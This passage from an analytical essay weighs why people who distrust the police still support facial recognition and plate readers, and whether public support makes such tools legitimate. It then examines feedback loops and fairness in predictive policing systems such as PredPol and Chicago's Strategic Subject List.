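A third possibility is that these people object to how the police run the readers, and the survey's other results favour it. Asked what would do most to raise their confidence, 41.8% of respondents chose independent external audits. And 57.5% said they would be more supportive if their own police department adopted the safeguards they had picked, while 2.9% said they would be less supportive. People who thought objecting was pointless would hardly expect an audit to matter. Still, it is easy to promise support in return for one's favourite safeguards,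 and the real increase would probably be smaller than these answers suggest.

To measure attachment properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to be asked either whether to install plate readers or whether to remove existing ones. If already having the cameras made no difference to opinion, about as many people would choose to install them as to keep them.

Some American communities have had a real choice about police surveillance technology. *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (Lipton, 2026) describes two November votes that both went against the technology. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, has a database of local governments that have cancelled or declined to renew plate reader contracts since the start of 2025. *Cities ditch license plate readers over privacy worries* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that councils were worried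 about privacy and about federal immigration agents getting local data. So objecting sometimes works, and neither resignation nor attachment to existing cameras is strong enough to save them everywhere. But opponents had already organised in these places, so the results are weak evidence about towns without organised opposition.

### Rules that people think exist

A person who distrusts the police can sensibly support a tool if she thinks the law controls how they use it, because she is then relying on judges and regulators. In Britain, she may be wrong about that control, because Parliament has not yet passed a specific law on police facial recognition.

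Many people in the UK don't know how lightly facial recognition is regulated. In a 2023 survey described in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition still far from a black and white issue in UK*, 42% of respondents correctly said that no law regulated the technology, a quarter thought one existed, and a third didn't know. The Policy Institute at King's College London and the campaign group Liberty surveyed more than 2,000 adults in June 2025, and King's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* reports "significant gaps in awareness" of how little regulation there is.

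This explanation requires both that many people wrongly believe a specific law exists and that this belief makes them more supportive. The 2023 percentages can't show the second. More than four in ten respondents to a poll for Liberty said that the police should use facial recognition only once laws were in place, but this doesn't show how many would withdraw their support on learning the facts. In the Home Office's survey, 36% of people didn't support facial recognition, so Liberty's four in ten could consist almost entirely of people who had no support to withdraw.

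There is better evidence that information about rules affects people. Respondents in the ICO's research became more comfortable with the phone app after learning the legal grounds for using it. The law that the Home Office promised in November 2026 would allow a larger test. When Parliament passes it, support should rise among people who knew there was no specific law, but not among those who thought one already existed. Pollsters would need to ask the same people about their beliefs before and after the law passes. An experiment would be quicker, because researchers could tell a random half of distrustful supporters that no such law exists yet. If their support hardly changed, we could discard this explanation.

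### Errors that fall on other people

People can more easily support a risky tool when they expect others to bear the risk. A man who has never been in trouble may think he has nothing to fear from a watchlist, however badly the police behave. If this explanation is right, support should be highest among people who are unlikely to face a false match or an unjustified stop, and it should fall when a mistake happens to them or to somebody like them.

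In Britain, white people and people aged 55 and over were more likely to support facial recognition. Among the ICO's respondents, 49% thought it may work less well for some groups and 63% were comfortable with police use of it, so at least 12% held both views. They may have thought that errors would be rare or that officers would catch them. The figures don't show whether they expected to be among those affected.

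In a poll of 2,000 British adults reported in GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*, 54% agreed that people who have committed no crime need not worry about police use of the technology, while about 60% feared a false identification. At least about one in seven must therefore have given both answers. Face Int, a biometric security firm with an interest in how the public sees such errors, sponsored the poll.

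Someone who thinks a false match won't happen to him will usually be right. POST counts ten false alerts out of 2,077 from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25. But errors may affect some people more than others, and someone who correctly judges his own risk to be small may not have considered other people's.

Indifference to other people's risks can't explain support for the tools in places like Detroit's Eastside, though it may explain some support in comfortable suburbs. The strongest evidence comes from the Detroit interviews, in which the women expected the errors to fall on people like them. One said she and her friends changed their hair so often that the software would keep getting them stopped. Another thought people of colour were much more likely to be misidentified, but was still somewhat glad the cameras were there. Black Canadians likewise reported both more concern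 about prediction software and more support for police AI.

### Answers from people who know little

Many respondents may have no settled opinion and choose whichever answer sounds reasonable. If so, support should shift with the wording of the question and the week's news, and the same person may give a different answer a month later.

People support police tools they know little about. In *Community Support for License Plate Recognition*, Merola, Lum and colleagues (2014) surveyed a random sample of 457 American residents and found substantial support for many uses of plate readers, although the public apparently knew little about the technology. A community survey by Florida State University also found broad support for police technologies and low awareness of the ones in use. Plate readers were the least popular.

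American opinion has also changed quickly. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* quotes a TechCrunch report on a 2026 YouGov survey of 20,000 people, in which 46% opposed Flock's cameras in their communities and 38% supported them. A year earlier, most respondents had supported them. That support can't have been very firm, though people may have had good reason to change their minds, because they had since learned how some officers used the cameras. By September 2026, 61% of Americans had heard of Flock's cameras, according to Navigator Research.

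The National Policing Institute found much firmer opinions about plate readers. Accurate but one-sided messages moved respondents' policy preferences by only 4.4 points in one direction and 3.0 in the other. In the Canadian survey a year earlier, one argument about cost had cut support for police AI by 11 points. The questions and countries differ, but we would expect this gap if opinions become firmer once a technology has been in the news. People who distrust the police but support a little-known tool may therefore be the easiest to persuade to change their minds.

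People who distrust the police won't necessarily all come to oppose the tools. Policing Insight's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, which summarises Ritchie and Gray's 2026 research, reports that public understanding of the technology lags far behind its accuracy. Some sceptics may be picturing the less accurate software of several years ago.

Weak opinions can't be the whole explanation, because people answering nearly at random would support the tools equally often whether or not they trusted the police. Such answers could still account for a good part of the 30% support among people with no trust in the police. The best test would be to interview distrustful supporters again a few months later and count how many still support the tools.

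### Telling the explanations apart

Des could have several of these reasons at once, but each explanation predicts something different about which distrustful people support a tool and what would reduce their support.

| Explanation | Who should support a tool without trusting the police | What should reduce their support |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | People who doubt officers' fairness but think the tool catches serious offenders | Poor results, or use against minor offences |
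| Check on biased officers | People who expect prejudice from officers | Learning how much officers still decide |
| Nothing better on offer | People in places with a lot of crime and poor services | A choice between the tool and other help at the same cost |
| Resignation | People who would remove the tool if they could | A real chance to remove it |
| Belief in existing rules | People who wrongly think that a specific law controls the tool | Learning that there is no such law |
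| Errors fall on others | People with little risk of a false match or an unjustified stop | A mistake that affects them or someone like them |
| Weakly held answers | People who know little about the tool | New arguments, different wording or bad news |

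## Whether public acceptance makes algorithmic policing legitimate

When the Home Office promised a law on facial recognition in November 2026, it said that a public consultation had shown "strong support for its use and its effectiveness in catching offenders", as well as a need for stronger safeguards. Officials seldom explain why support should count in a tool's favour, but the reasoning seems to be roughly this:

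1. Most people support the tool.
2. People who support the tool consent to it.
3. The British police are legitimate because they police by consent.
4. So police use of the tool is legitimate.

The Home Office doesn't rely on public support alone, or it would have no reason to create a watchdog. But without some argument that support adds to legitimacy, it is hard to see why a figure like 64% should reassure anyone who doubts that the police have the right to scan faces.

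The first premise is true of police facial recognition in Britain, where POST lists three other pieces of research with results similar to the Home Office's, including one by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. The premise is false of American plate readers, which more people now oppose than support. Even in Britain, the public does not support every use of facial recognition. Only 37% of the Home Office's respondents accepted live cameras in residential streets, so anyone who thinks popularity makes a use legitimate should also think unpopularity counts against using them there.

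It also matters what people are supporting. The Home Office reports public support for a specific law in the introduction to *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its full consultation response. People who like the cameras and people who want to restrict them could both support that law.

### Support and consent

Answering a survey differs from consenting to an operation. A patient who consents knows roughly what the surgeon will do, can refuse, and can expect the surgeon to respect a refusal. Nobody asked the Home Office's 3,920 respondents for permission, and no police force had promised not to deploy its vans if they said no.

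Many supporters also know little about what they support. Duan (2020), in *Governing Live Automated Facial Recognition Systems for Policing in England and Wales*, cites the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2019 survey, in which 96% of respondents knew little or nothing about police use of facial recognition and 67% were comfortable with it. At least 63% were therefore comfortable with it while knowing little or nothing about it.

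The argument can still hold, because patients don't understand surgery either and rely on other people to check the surgeon. Duan thinks something similar can work for police technology, with specialists examining it for a public that lacks the time and expertise. But in 2020 the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, one of those specialists, had no powers of inspection or enforcement. People who were comfortable because they assumed somebody was checking the technology were relying on a weaker check than they probably imagined.

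Support can also be conditional. In the foreword to the Home Office's consultation paper *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, wrote that the public seemed to support the technology "if it is used with the necessary safeguards". Conditional consent doesn't hold if the conditions aren't met, so whether the police have the public's consent depends on what the conditions are. In the ICO's survey, 91% thought that every force should follow the same rules. The current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, says in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that the live deployments he has recently watched differed in practice from force to force. So at least one very popular condition is not yet met.

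Some support is only resignation, like Tom's. He refused at the public meeting and on the petition, so counting his later "fairly comfortable" as consent would be perverse.

The government's standard for consent is stricter than the second premise. Its Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, first issued in 2013, describes proper use of cameras in public as "surveillance by consent", and adds that this "must be informed consent and not assumed by a system operator". Duan argues that the authorities assumed the public's consent to CCTV in the 1990s, when cameras spread before anyone had systematically evaluated them.

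### The majority and the people officers stop

Policing by consent has always meant the collective consent of the public. According to a definition that the Home Office published in 2012, the power of the police comes from this common consent, and no individual can withdraw from it. This is sensible, since otherwise criminals could exempt themselves from policing. But the third premise therefore uses "consent" in a different sense from the second. In the British tradition, the public consents to the police as an institution, as Ruth does. Des supports one of their tools but may think they have lost the right to use any of them, so his "yes" to the cameras is hardly evidence that he consents to the police.

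Collective consent also does not establish what the police may do to the people who bear most of the burden. Suppose 80% of a town wanted the police to search every house on one street without warrants, and the people who lived there objected. Few of us would think the majority's support justified the searches. A face scan is much less intrusive than a house search, but it raises the same problem. Most people who walk past a camera lose a second of privacy at most, while a few are stopped, some of them repeatedly. When the majority supports the cameras, it is partly agreeing to a burden on other people.

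Rights exist partly to limit such agreements. Webster says that live facial recognition conflicts directly with fundamental rights, including privacy and peaceful assembly. Under human rights law, the police therefore need an adequate legal basis, a legitimate aim and a proportionate method, and public support can't replace any of them. Live facial recognition was popular when the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, without an adequate legal framework. The ruling came in August 2020, less than a year after the Ada Lovelace Institute published its survey.

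Some of the people officers stop most often might vote for the cameras. Des's sons might want the man who robbed their grandmother caught as much as their father does, and the Detroit residents who expected to be misidentified were often glad of the cameras anyway. That is a reason to ask them, since a national percentage mostly reflects other people's views.

### Beetham's three tests

If the public believed, on good information, that the police had a right to use facial recognition, the police would have perceived legitimacy, but not necessarily normative legitimacy. The political theorist David Beetham attacked the step from one to the other in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). The sociologist Max Weber had taught social scientists to treat power as legitimate when people believe it is, and Beetham objected that this makes legitimacy a matter of good public relations.

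He proposed three tests instead. The powerful must acquire and use their power according to established rules. Beliefs shared by the powerful and the people under them must justify those rules. And the people under them must show consent through actions, such as taking part in an election or making an agreement.

A poll provides evidence for only one of these tests. The first test is legality, and the police had a legal basis for using the cameras in Croydon, though the Home Office admits that to understand it a resident would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the force's own policies. The second test depends on what people believe, which polls can measure. Nearly everybody thinks that the police should catch rapists, and most people accept live cameras for finding suspects at least sometimes, so shared beliefs could justify some deployments.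 The third test requires people to do something that expresses consent, and a survey answer only expresses an opinion. Walking past the cameras doesn't express consent either, because people have to get to the shops.

Beetham's tests aren't a complete account of normative legitimacy. He wanted to help social scientists understand power in particular societies, so his second test relies on whatever beliefs a society shares. If most of a town thought that young black men were dangerous, stopping them would fail this test unless the young men shared the belief. But people who grow up with unequal treatment sometimes come to accept it, and then a practice could pass the test and still be wrong.

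### Legitimacy as a dialogue

In a 2012 article, Bottoms and Tankebe criticised researchers for studying only what the public thinks of the police. They see legitimacy as a never-ending exchange in which the police claim a right to do something, the people affected accept or reject the claim, and the police respond with a new claim. The exchange involves several audiences, who may give different answers.

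On this view, a poll is one reply among many, and what matters is whether the police listen. The history of facial recognition in England and Wales fits this quite well. Forces began trials in 2016, campaigners and a court objected, the government consulted, and it has now promised a law, a code of practice and a watchdog. Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, told the Home Office that live facial recognition "had a difficult start" and that the consultation was needed to make sure the public found it acceptable.

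Researchers have begun to apply the idea to facial recognition in more detail. They treat each new police technology as a claim to more power, and they transfer the four elements of procedural justice from the roadside to the decision to buy and use it:

- *Voice.* The communities most affected can influence whether the police adopt the tool and what limits it has, and they keep that influence after the police start using it. A web form for comments is not enough.
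- *Neutrality.* The police publish where their images come from, let outsiders test the software for bias, and use it only when a case meets fixed criteria, much as North American forces do before they issue an alert about an abducted child.
- *Respect.* The police don't scan people indiscriminately, and they accept tighter controls for more intrusive tools.
- *Trustworthy motives.* The police are honest about what the tool is for and what it can't do, and people can get a remedy when it goes wrong.

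The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's national force, used software from Clearview AI, a company that had collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. The public could respond only after the force had begun using it. In 2021 Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that the force had broken federal privacy law.

These proposals would probably improve police decisions. It is less clear that the public would see the police as more legitimate, because nobody seems to have tested this. The field trials in which officers treated people more fairly hardly changed perceived legitimacy, which gives some reason for doubt.

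A dialogue can also be lopsided, since the police or the government usually decide when to ask and what to ask about. According to *Police use of facial recognition technology*, an article on making policy together with the public, people need accurate information at the outset and a chance to discuss it, and they should have a say in buying the technology as well as using it. The British consultation was about the rules. Computer Weekly reported Liberty's complaint that the government had opened it with a pledge to ramp up use. In January 2026, before the consultation had closed, ministers announced the increase from ten vans to 50. Respondents could hope to influence the law, but they had little chance of influencing whether the police got more vans.

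### A hearing after the decision

MacCoun worried that asking people too late may still make them feel better. His 2005 review called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword". People more readily accept a result that goes against them if the procedure seemed fair. This helps an honest judge, who has to disappoint somebody in every case. It equally helps an authority that wants people to accept an unfair result and would rather give them a hearing than change it.

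In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment with 179 students, those who could comment before the experimenter set the target thought the procedure fairest, but even a comment that came too late to change the target made the procedure seem fairer. This suggests that a hearing may need to involve little to seem fair. The students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of having a say, and a cynical official could exploit the part it didn't explain.

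Applied to the vans, the experiment would suggest that filling in the consultation made some people happier with a decision they couldn't change. That is a big extrapolation, because the students had little at stake and were rating the fairness of a procedure, which is different from accepting years of surveillance.

In a 1987 study of people's dealings with the police and the courts, Tyler found that having a say made the procedure seem fairer only if people believed the official had considered what they said. An obviously empty hearing therefore should not have this effect, but a skilled official can produce it by pretending to consider what people say.

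A better reply is that people find out when the police ignore their objections. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues found a "frustration effect", in which people who had been given a say sometimes resented an unfair result more than people who had not, for instance after learning that others also thought it unfair. Residents can likewise talk to each other and learn that others also think the result unfair.

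Defenders of the theory can also point out that it requires officials to behave differently, not just seem different. The trained officers in Weisburd and colleagues' trial made far fewer arrests. And if nine months of better conduct barely raised perceived legitimacy, a token gesture is unlikely to raise it much. MacCoun's warning therefore seems right about how people feel after a single decision, but less worrying for their long-term view of the police. It still damages the argument from consent, which fails if a sham hearing can ever produce acceptance.

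### The case for counting public support

Someone has to decide how much privacy to give up to catch more criminals, and reasonable people disagree about it. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended majority decisions on such questions, including questions about rights, because they give every person's view the same weight. If the government ignored the 64%, it would be replacing the public's judgment with that of officials, judges or campaigners. Campaigners can't claim to speak for the people most at risk unless those people agree with them.

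Refusing a tool also harms people who may never hear about the decision. The next victim of a man whom the cameras would have caught has rights too. Public support has also lasted, as British comfort with watchlist searches was almost the same in 2020 and 2026.

This is a good case for taking public opinion seriously, and a government that banned facial recognition outright despite public support would owe people a strong explanation. But Waldron was defending votes, particularly votes in a legislature after open debate. He also said in a 2006 essay that his case against letting judges overrule legislatures assumes that democratic institutions work well and that society takes rights seriously. In a poll, the sponsor chooses the question, nobody has to hear the other side, and no one can be voted out over the answer.

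Parliament could turn this diffuse support into law, which would have more authority. Webster expects the new rules in a Police Reform Bill, which members would have to defend to their constituents and which could set limits that courts enforce. Local votes can also give public opinion more authority, as when American voters rejected surveillance technology in November. Officials who cite polls showing public support should give at least as much weight to votes against the technology.

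Public support is a good reason for legislators to consider authorising a tool, and good evidence of which uses people think are worth the drawbacks. It doesn't permit the police to use the tool before legislators have acted, or excuse them from justifying each use to the people it affects.

### Opinions after deliberation

If people answer polls without much information, one remedy is to inform them first. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* describes a British attempt to do this. Between February and October 2020, the institute brought together 50 members of the public with varied backgrounds and political attitudes. Over 60 hours of workshops, they questioned police strategists, developers, regulators and campaigners about facial recognition and other biometric technologies.

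The council didn't reject the technology. Its recommendations, published in 2021, called for more comprehensive legislation, an independent body with real authority, and minimum standards for designing and using biometric tools. All three reappear in some form in the government's plans of November 2026. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023), the institute and the ICO went back to the council's members in November 2022 to ask what they thought of the ICO's proposed approach to biometric data. Returning to the same people with a concrete proposal is closer to Bottoms and Tankebe's dialogue than any poll is.

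A second exercise covered police AI in general. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication*, 58 people heard from specialists in online and in-person workshops. AI's speed impressed them, and they thought it could reduce human error, but they were far less comfortable with AI working without human oversight, especially when it made decisions. They expected the police to review a system's output before acting on it.

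Informed people therefore seem to end up with views close to those of poll respondents, who also support the tools and want an officer to check the matches. This counts against the suspicion that support would collapse if people knew more. Deliberation adds detail about the conditions people attach to their support, because a group that has spent days on the subject can say what kind of regulator it wants, while a poll respondent can only tick "independent oversight".

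A group of fifty people can't represent a country, and people willing to give up days to discuss biometrics are probably unusual. The organisers also choose the experts, and the Ada Lovelace Institute has itself argued for tighter regulation. A deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, would give a fairer comparison. Researchers question a random sample, let its members hear evidence and argue, and then ask the same questions again to measure any change in support.

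The Home Office set up its public dialogue on facial recognition, published in 2026, to hear from under-represented groups who might not answer an ordinary consultation, so it isn't a second measure of national opinion. It addresses the weakest point in the argument from consent because it includes people whom a national majority can outvote. The Home Office lists the dialogue among the evidence it considered, alongside the survey of 3,920 adults. The press announcement on the same day mentioned the consultation and the strong support, but not the dialogue. Once the government publishes its bill, anyone can compare the conditions that participants set with the ones that became law.

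## Predictive policing and fairness without an encounter

Des's sons met the officers who stopped them and could at least ask why. If the officers had been on that street because software had marked it as a likely place for burglaries, they could have been as courteous as the officers at the Queensland roadblocks. But they couldn't have explained why the street was chosen, because they hadn't chosen it.

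### From crime records to a patrol

PredPol, a product that Los Angeles and other American cities have used, divides a city into small squares and estimates a crime rate for each. The idea comes from earthquake research, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give a simple version of the model, in which a square's expected rate at time *t* is

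λ(t) = μ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's ordinary rate, and the sum adds a temporary increase for each past crime there, where tᵢ is the time of the crime. θ is the predicted number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary this morning would add 0.02 expected crimes a day. That increase would halve in a week and almost disappear within two months. The software estimates these numbers from past records, and officers patrol the squares with the highest rates. Any crimes they find there go into the records used for the next forecast.

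According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's makers say that leaving out race data removes the danger of the civil rights violations seen with other predictive tools. But the formula also leaves out unrecorded crimes, so it forecasts where the police will record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model for a 2012 trial that RAND, an American research institute, evaluated. The model used past crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the season to estimate the chance that each 400-foot-wide square would have at least one property crime in the next month. Maps showed squares in orange if the chance was 40% to 60% and in red if it was higher. Analysts soon found that they needed to run the model only once a month because the coloured squares hardly changed, so the forecast was probably close to an ordinary map of past crime.

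### From arrest records to a visit

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version of the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, which used a model from the Illinois Institute of Technology to make forecasts about individuals. For each person with an arrest record, the model counted how many of the people arrested alongside them had later died in a homicide. It also counted homicide victims who had been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. The model used links from the past five years, gave more weight to recent ones, and used a curve to convert the total into a risk relative to the general public's. Some people's risk came out thousands of times higher, which was probably a statistical quirk, so the developers capped the score at "500+".

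Police headquarters then reviewed the scores, added its own intelligence and put 426 people on the list in March 2013. The commanders of the city's 22 districts decided what to do about the people listed. In seven districts, officers went looking for them, usually at home. In ten, officers approached people on the list if they happened to notice them, and in the other five they did some of both.

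A man could therefore attract police attention because his friends had died. Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old black Chicagoan without a violent record, learned he was on the list when an officer came unannounced and warned him not to commit crimes, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*.

Later versions used different information, including a person's own arrests, their age at the latest arrest and whether they had been shot. They also covered far more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) counted 399,412 people with scores in July 2018, because the model scored everyone the police had arrested in a four-year period.

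### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Forecasts trained on police records can lead to new records that seem to confirm their mistakes. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 200 crimes a month. Only out of habit, the police assign six patrols to North and four to South. Each patrol finds ten crimes a month, so the police record 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. Now the force gets two more patrols every month, and software decides where they go.

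The table shows how many crimes patrols find in North and South under three rules. The first sends every extra patrol to the district with more recorded crime. The second shares the extra patrols in proportion to recorded crime. The third uses only reports from victims, not what patrols find. A quarter of victims in each district call the police, so the software counts 50 crimes in each and splits the extra patrols evenly.

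| Month | All to the higher district | Shared in proportion | Victim reports only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| 1 | 80 and 40 | 72 and 48 | 70 and 50 |
| 2 | 100 and 40 | 84 and 56 | 80 and 60 |
| 3 | 120 and 40 | 96 and 64 | 90 and 70 |
| 4 | 140 and 40 | 108 and 72 | 100 and 80 |

Under the first rule, patrols soon find three and a half times as much crime in North as in South, and a commander would think the software had been right. If patrols are shared in proportion, which seems fairer, North still keeps 60% of the recorded crime permanently, and the gap between North and South grows from 20 crimes to 36. With victim reports, the gap stays at 20, so North's share slowly falls. It would fall to half immediately if the force also redistributed the ten original patrols.

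Ensign and colleagues proved a similar result for an officer who chooses a district at random each day, with probability proportional to its past records. If two districts have equal crime but North starts with 60 records and the other with 40, North's long-run share of visits depends on chance. It averages 60%, is nearly always between 50% and 70%, and has no tendency to move towards the correct 50%. The distortion is worse when the districts differ slightly. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the officer eventually goes to the second district every day.

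One remedy is to adjust crime counts for how hard the police looked. If six patrols find 60 crimes in one district and four find 40 in another, both districts have ten crimes per patrol, so their estimated crime rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records at random. If officers spend 90% of their time in one district, the software discards 90% of the crimes they find there. In simulations with Oakland data, this brought the forecasts close to the true rates. The method works only if police keep good logs of where officers went and officers notice crime equally well everywhere. If officers ignore cannabis in one district and make arrests for it in the other, the correction will fail.

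Victim reports have a weakness too. If only 15% of victims in South call the police, perhaps because they don't trust them, the software receives reports of 50 crimes in North and 30 in South. North again appears to have more crime, and South gets less protection than it needs. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulates crime in Bogotá and finds that software predicts fewer hot spots in districts where victims report less, whatever the true amount of crime.

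The best-known evidence of racial bias also comes from a simulation. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed Oakland's drug crime records into PredPol's published algorithm, which would have sent the police disproportionately to black and Latino neighbourhoods. The company replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it leaves drug crime out of its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This answer is fair but incomplete. Police mostly learn of burglaries from victims, so patrols should distort burglary records less, but unequal reporting would still distort them.

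Ordinary maps of recent crime can also make patrols more uneven over time. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. PredPol's method detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to black and white neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more unevenly spread between neighbourhoods over time in all eight, while patrols based on a map of the past month's crime did so in six. When the simulation used all types of crime, the extra patrols tended to shift towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies of other cities had found.

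The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as the true ones, so it can't reveal bias already in the records. The simulated patrols also never deter crime. The simulation is still good evidence that a police force doesn't necessarily become fair by giving up its software and going back to a map.

### Fair treatment by a score

Most research on technology in police contact involves people who have some contact with the police. Bradford and colleagues had participants read an online chat in which a victim reported a crime. All participants read the same chat, but some were told that the police operator was a person and others that it was a chatbot. Participants preferred the person and thought the person's explanations were clearer. They did not rate the chatbot significantly lower on neutrality or on how it treated the victim. Bradford and colleagues also review research suggesting that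 software conveys neutrality more easily than it gives people a voice, and that people doubt whether a machine can recognise their worth. If so, politeness from a machine may do little to show people that they belong.

The victim in the chat knows that she has contacted the police, and she gets an answer. Someone with a risk score may not know that the police are assessing them and may have no one to answer their questions. The four elements of procedural justice can still apply, but mostly to records and rules, because there may be no conversation to judge.

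Software that applies one formula to everybody can seem neutral and still produce unfair results, as happened with North and South because their records were lopsided. Chicago's model counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction, so an arrest could raise a man's score even after a court had acquitted him. The programme was supposed to identify future victims as well as offenders, but a gunshot victim whom the police had never arrested got no score, because the police had no identity number for victims.

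Voice requires notice, since nobody can dispute a score they don't know about. According to Upturn (2017), a group that studies technology and justice, advocates spent years trying to find out whether the list had 426 names or 30,000. They got the data, without identities, only after the *Chicago Sun-Times* fought a legal battle for it. Notice wouldn't have been enough by itself, because the police didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who stayed out of trouble for two years of that period would have kept the same score.

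Respect depends partly on what officers think a score means. All sworn officers could look up the scores, whatever their duties. About 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share of members and associates at about 95%, and an intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score was in a gang. An officer who believed this might be polite when visiting a man's home and still treat him as a gang member.

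Trustworthy motives were the hardest to establish, because the police used the scores to help decide whom to refer to social services but could also use them to help select people for tougher prosecution. Even the visits that offered help came with a threat, since people who had received one could face harsher charges if the police arrested them again. A man who heard that the police were worried about him had good reason to wonder whether they meant his safety or the crimes he might commit.

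A woman who lives in a heavily patrolled square has no personal score to contest. She sees more officers, and if they are friendly she may well rate the police highly in a survey, without knowing that they were sent because of faulty records. The survey would measure the officers' manners but not the quality of the forecast. She could only have a say collectively, for example at a meeting where residents compare the forecasts with patrol logs and victims' reports. Telling her about the software might also reduce her trust in the police. In Hobson and colleagues' study, readers trusted a patrol decision less when an algorithm had made it.

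### Whether the forecasts prevented crime

Shreveport's trial randomly assigned three districts to use forecasts and three similar districts to use ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for special patrols. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more where officers used the forecasts. But the trial had only six districts and small, erratic crime counts, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

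Over the first four months, two of the forecast districts had 35% less property crime a month than their comparison districts. Officers there went out in pairs and told many of the people they stopped that they wanted information about local property crime. The third district put in fewer hours and concentrated on drugs and truancy, and its crime did not change significantly. The monthly hours spent on the forecast patrols fell by more than 60% over the trial, and the early gains disappeared. This suggests that what officers did in the coloured squares mattered more than how the police chose the squares, though evidence from two districts under one command isn't conclusive. RAND also lists better community relations among the successes, so a forecast can lead to encounters that residents find reasonable.

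In Chicago, Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who weren't on it, weighting the comparison group to match on age, arrests, links to victims and other factors. People on the list were not significantly more or less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide, but the police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest them for a shooting. That estimate rests on nine arrests, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers think officers may have used the list, a forecast of who would be killed, to look for suspects after shootings, which may have helped to solve some cases.

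The first list was also a poor forecast. In the year after its release, three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims were on it. People on the list died at more than 200 times the rate of residents without a criminal record, but more than 99% of them survived the year, so their risk was still too low to help police decide whom to visit.

Prediction apparently improved in a later version of the model. Its developers reported that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Other claims of success are harder to interpret. *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"* (Miller, 2016) reports that after one weekend in May 2016, the police superintendent said about 78% of the people killed had been on the list. This isn't impressive if "on the list" meant having a score, because 79% of the homicide victims in RAND's study had criminal histories, but it would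 be remarkable if it meant being among the 1,300 or so people with the highest scores.

Better predictions would still have needed a better plan for using them. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the meetings where headquarters held commanders to account, and more than two-thirds didn't mention the list. According to Fortune (2016), John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed the programme's failure more on how the police carried it out than on the idea of prediction. That seems right for the later years, when the police had a stronger model but didn't keep its scores up to date, though the first version was also inaccurate.

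Chicago ended the programme in November 2019, and the immediate reason seems to have been money. Federal grants of $3.8 million had paid for the models, and the last grant ran out that September. The police had no plan to continue without it and had never obtained the algorithm from the university. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, pointed to years of public criticism and a study showing that the databases were ineffective. Both probably made the programme harder to save, but the police had kept it going for three years after RAND's evaluation.

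### Los Angeles

Operation LASER, which began in Los Angeles in 2011, marked out zones for extra patrols and ranked people by points. A person got five points each for gang membership, a violent record, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation, plus one point for each recent contact with the police. The last rule recreates the North and South problem for individuals, because a stop adds a point, a higher rank draws more attention from officers, and more attention leads to more stops.

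In March 2019 the inspector general of the city's Police Commission reported that 44% of the people on the list had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The police had already suspended the list in 2018, under pressure from campaigners, and they dropped the zones in April 2019. LASER's main failures were procedural. The police applied loose criteria inconsistently, and the people on the list had no routine way to challenge their ranking.

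PredPol lasted a year longer. The inspector general could not tell whether it had reduced crime, because the data on how long officers spent in the squares were unreliable. The police stopped using it in April 2020 and blamed the pandemic's effect on their budget, although campaigners had opposed it for years.

The evidence on PredPol's accuracy is better than this ending suggests. Saunders and colleagues describe a field experiment, whose authors included the software's developers, in which PredPol's method predicted crime better than police analysts did and reduced crime. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) write in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that evaluations of tools such as PredPol have shown no benefit, but the two evaluations they cite are of Shreveport and Chicago, which used other models.

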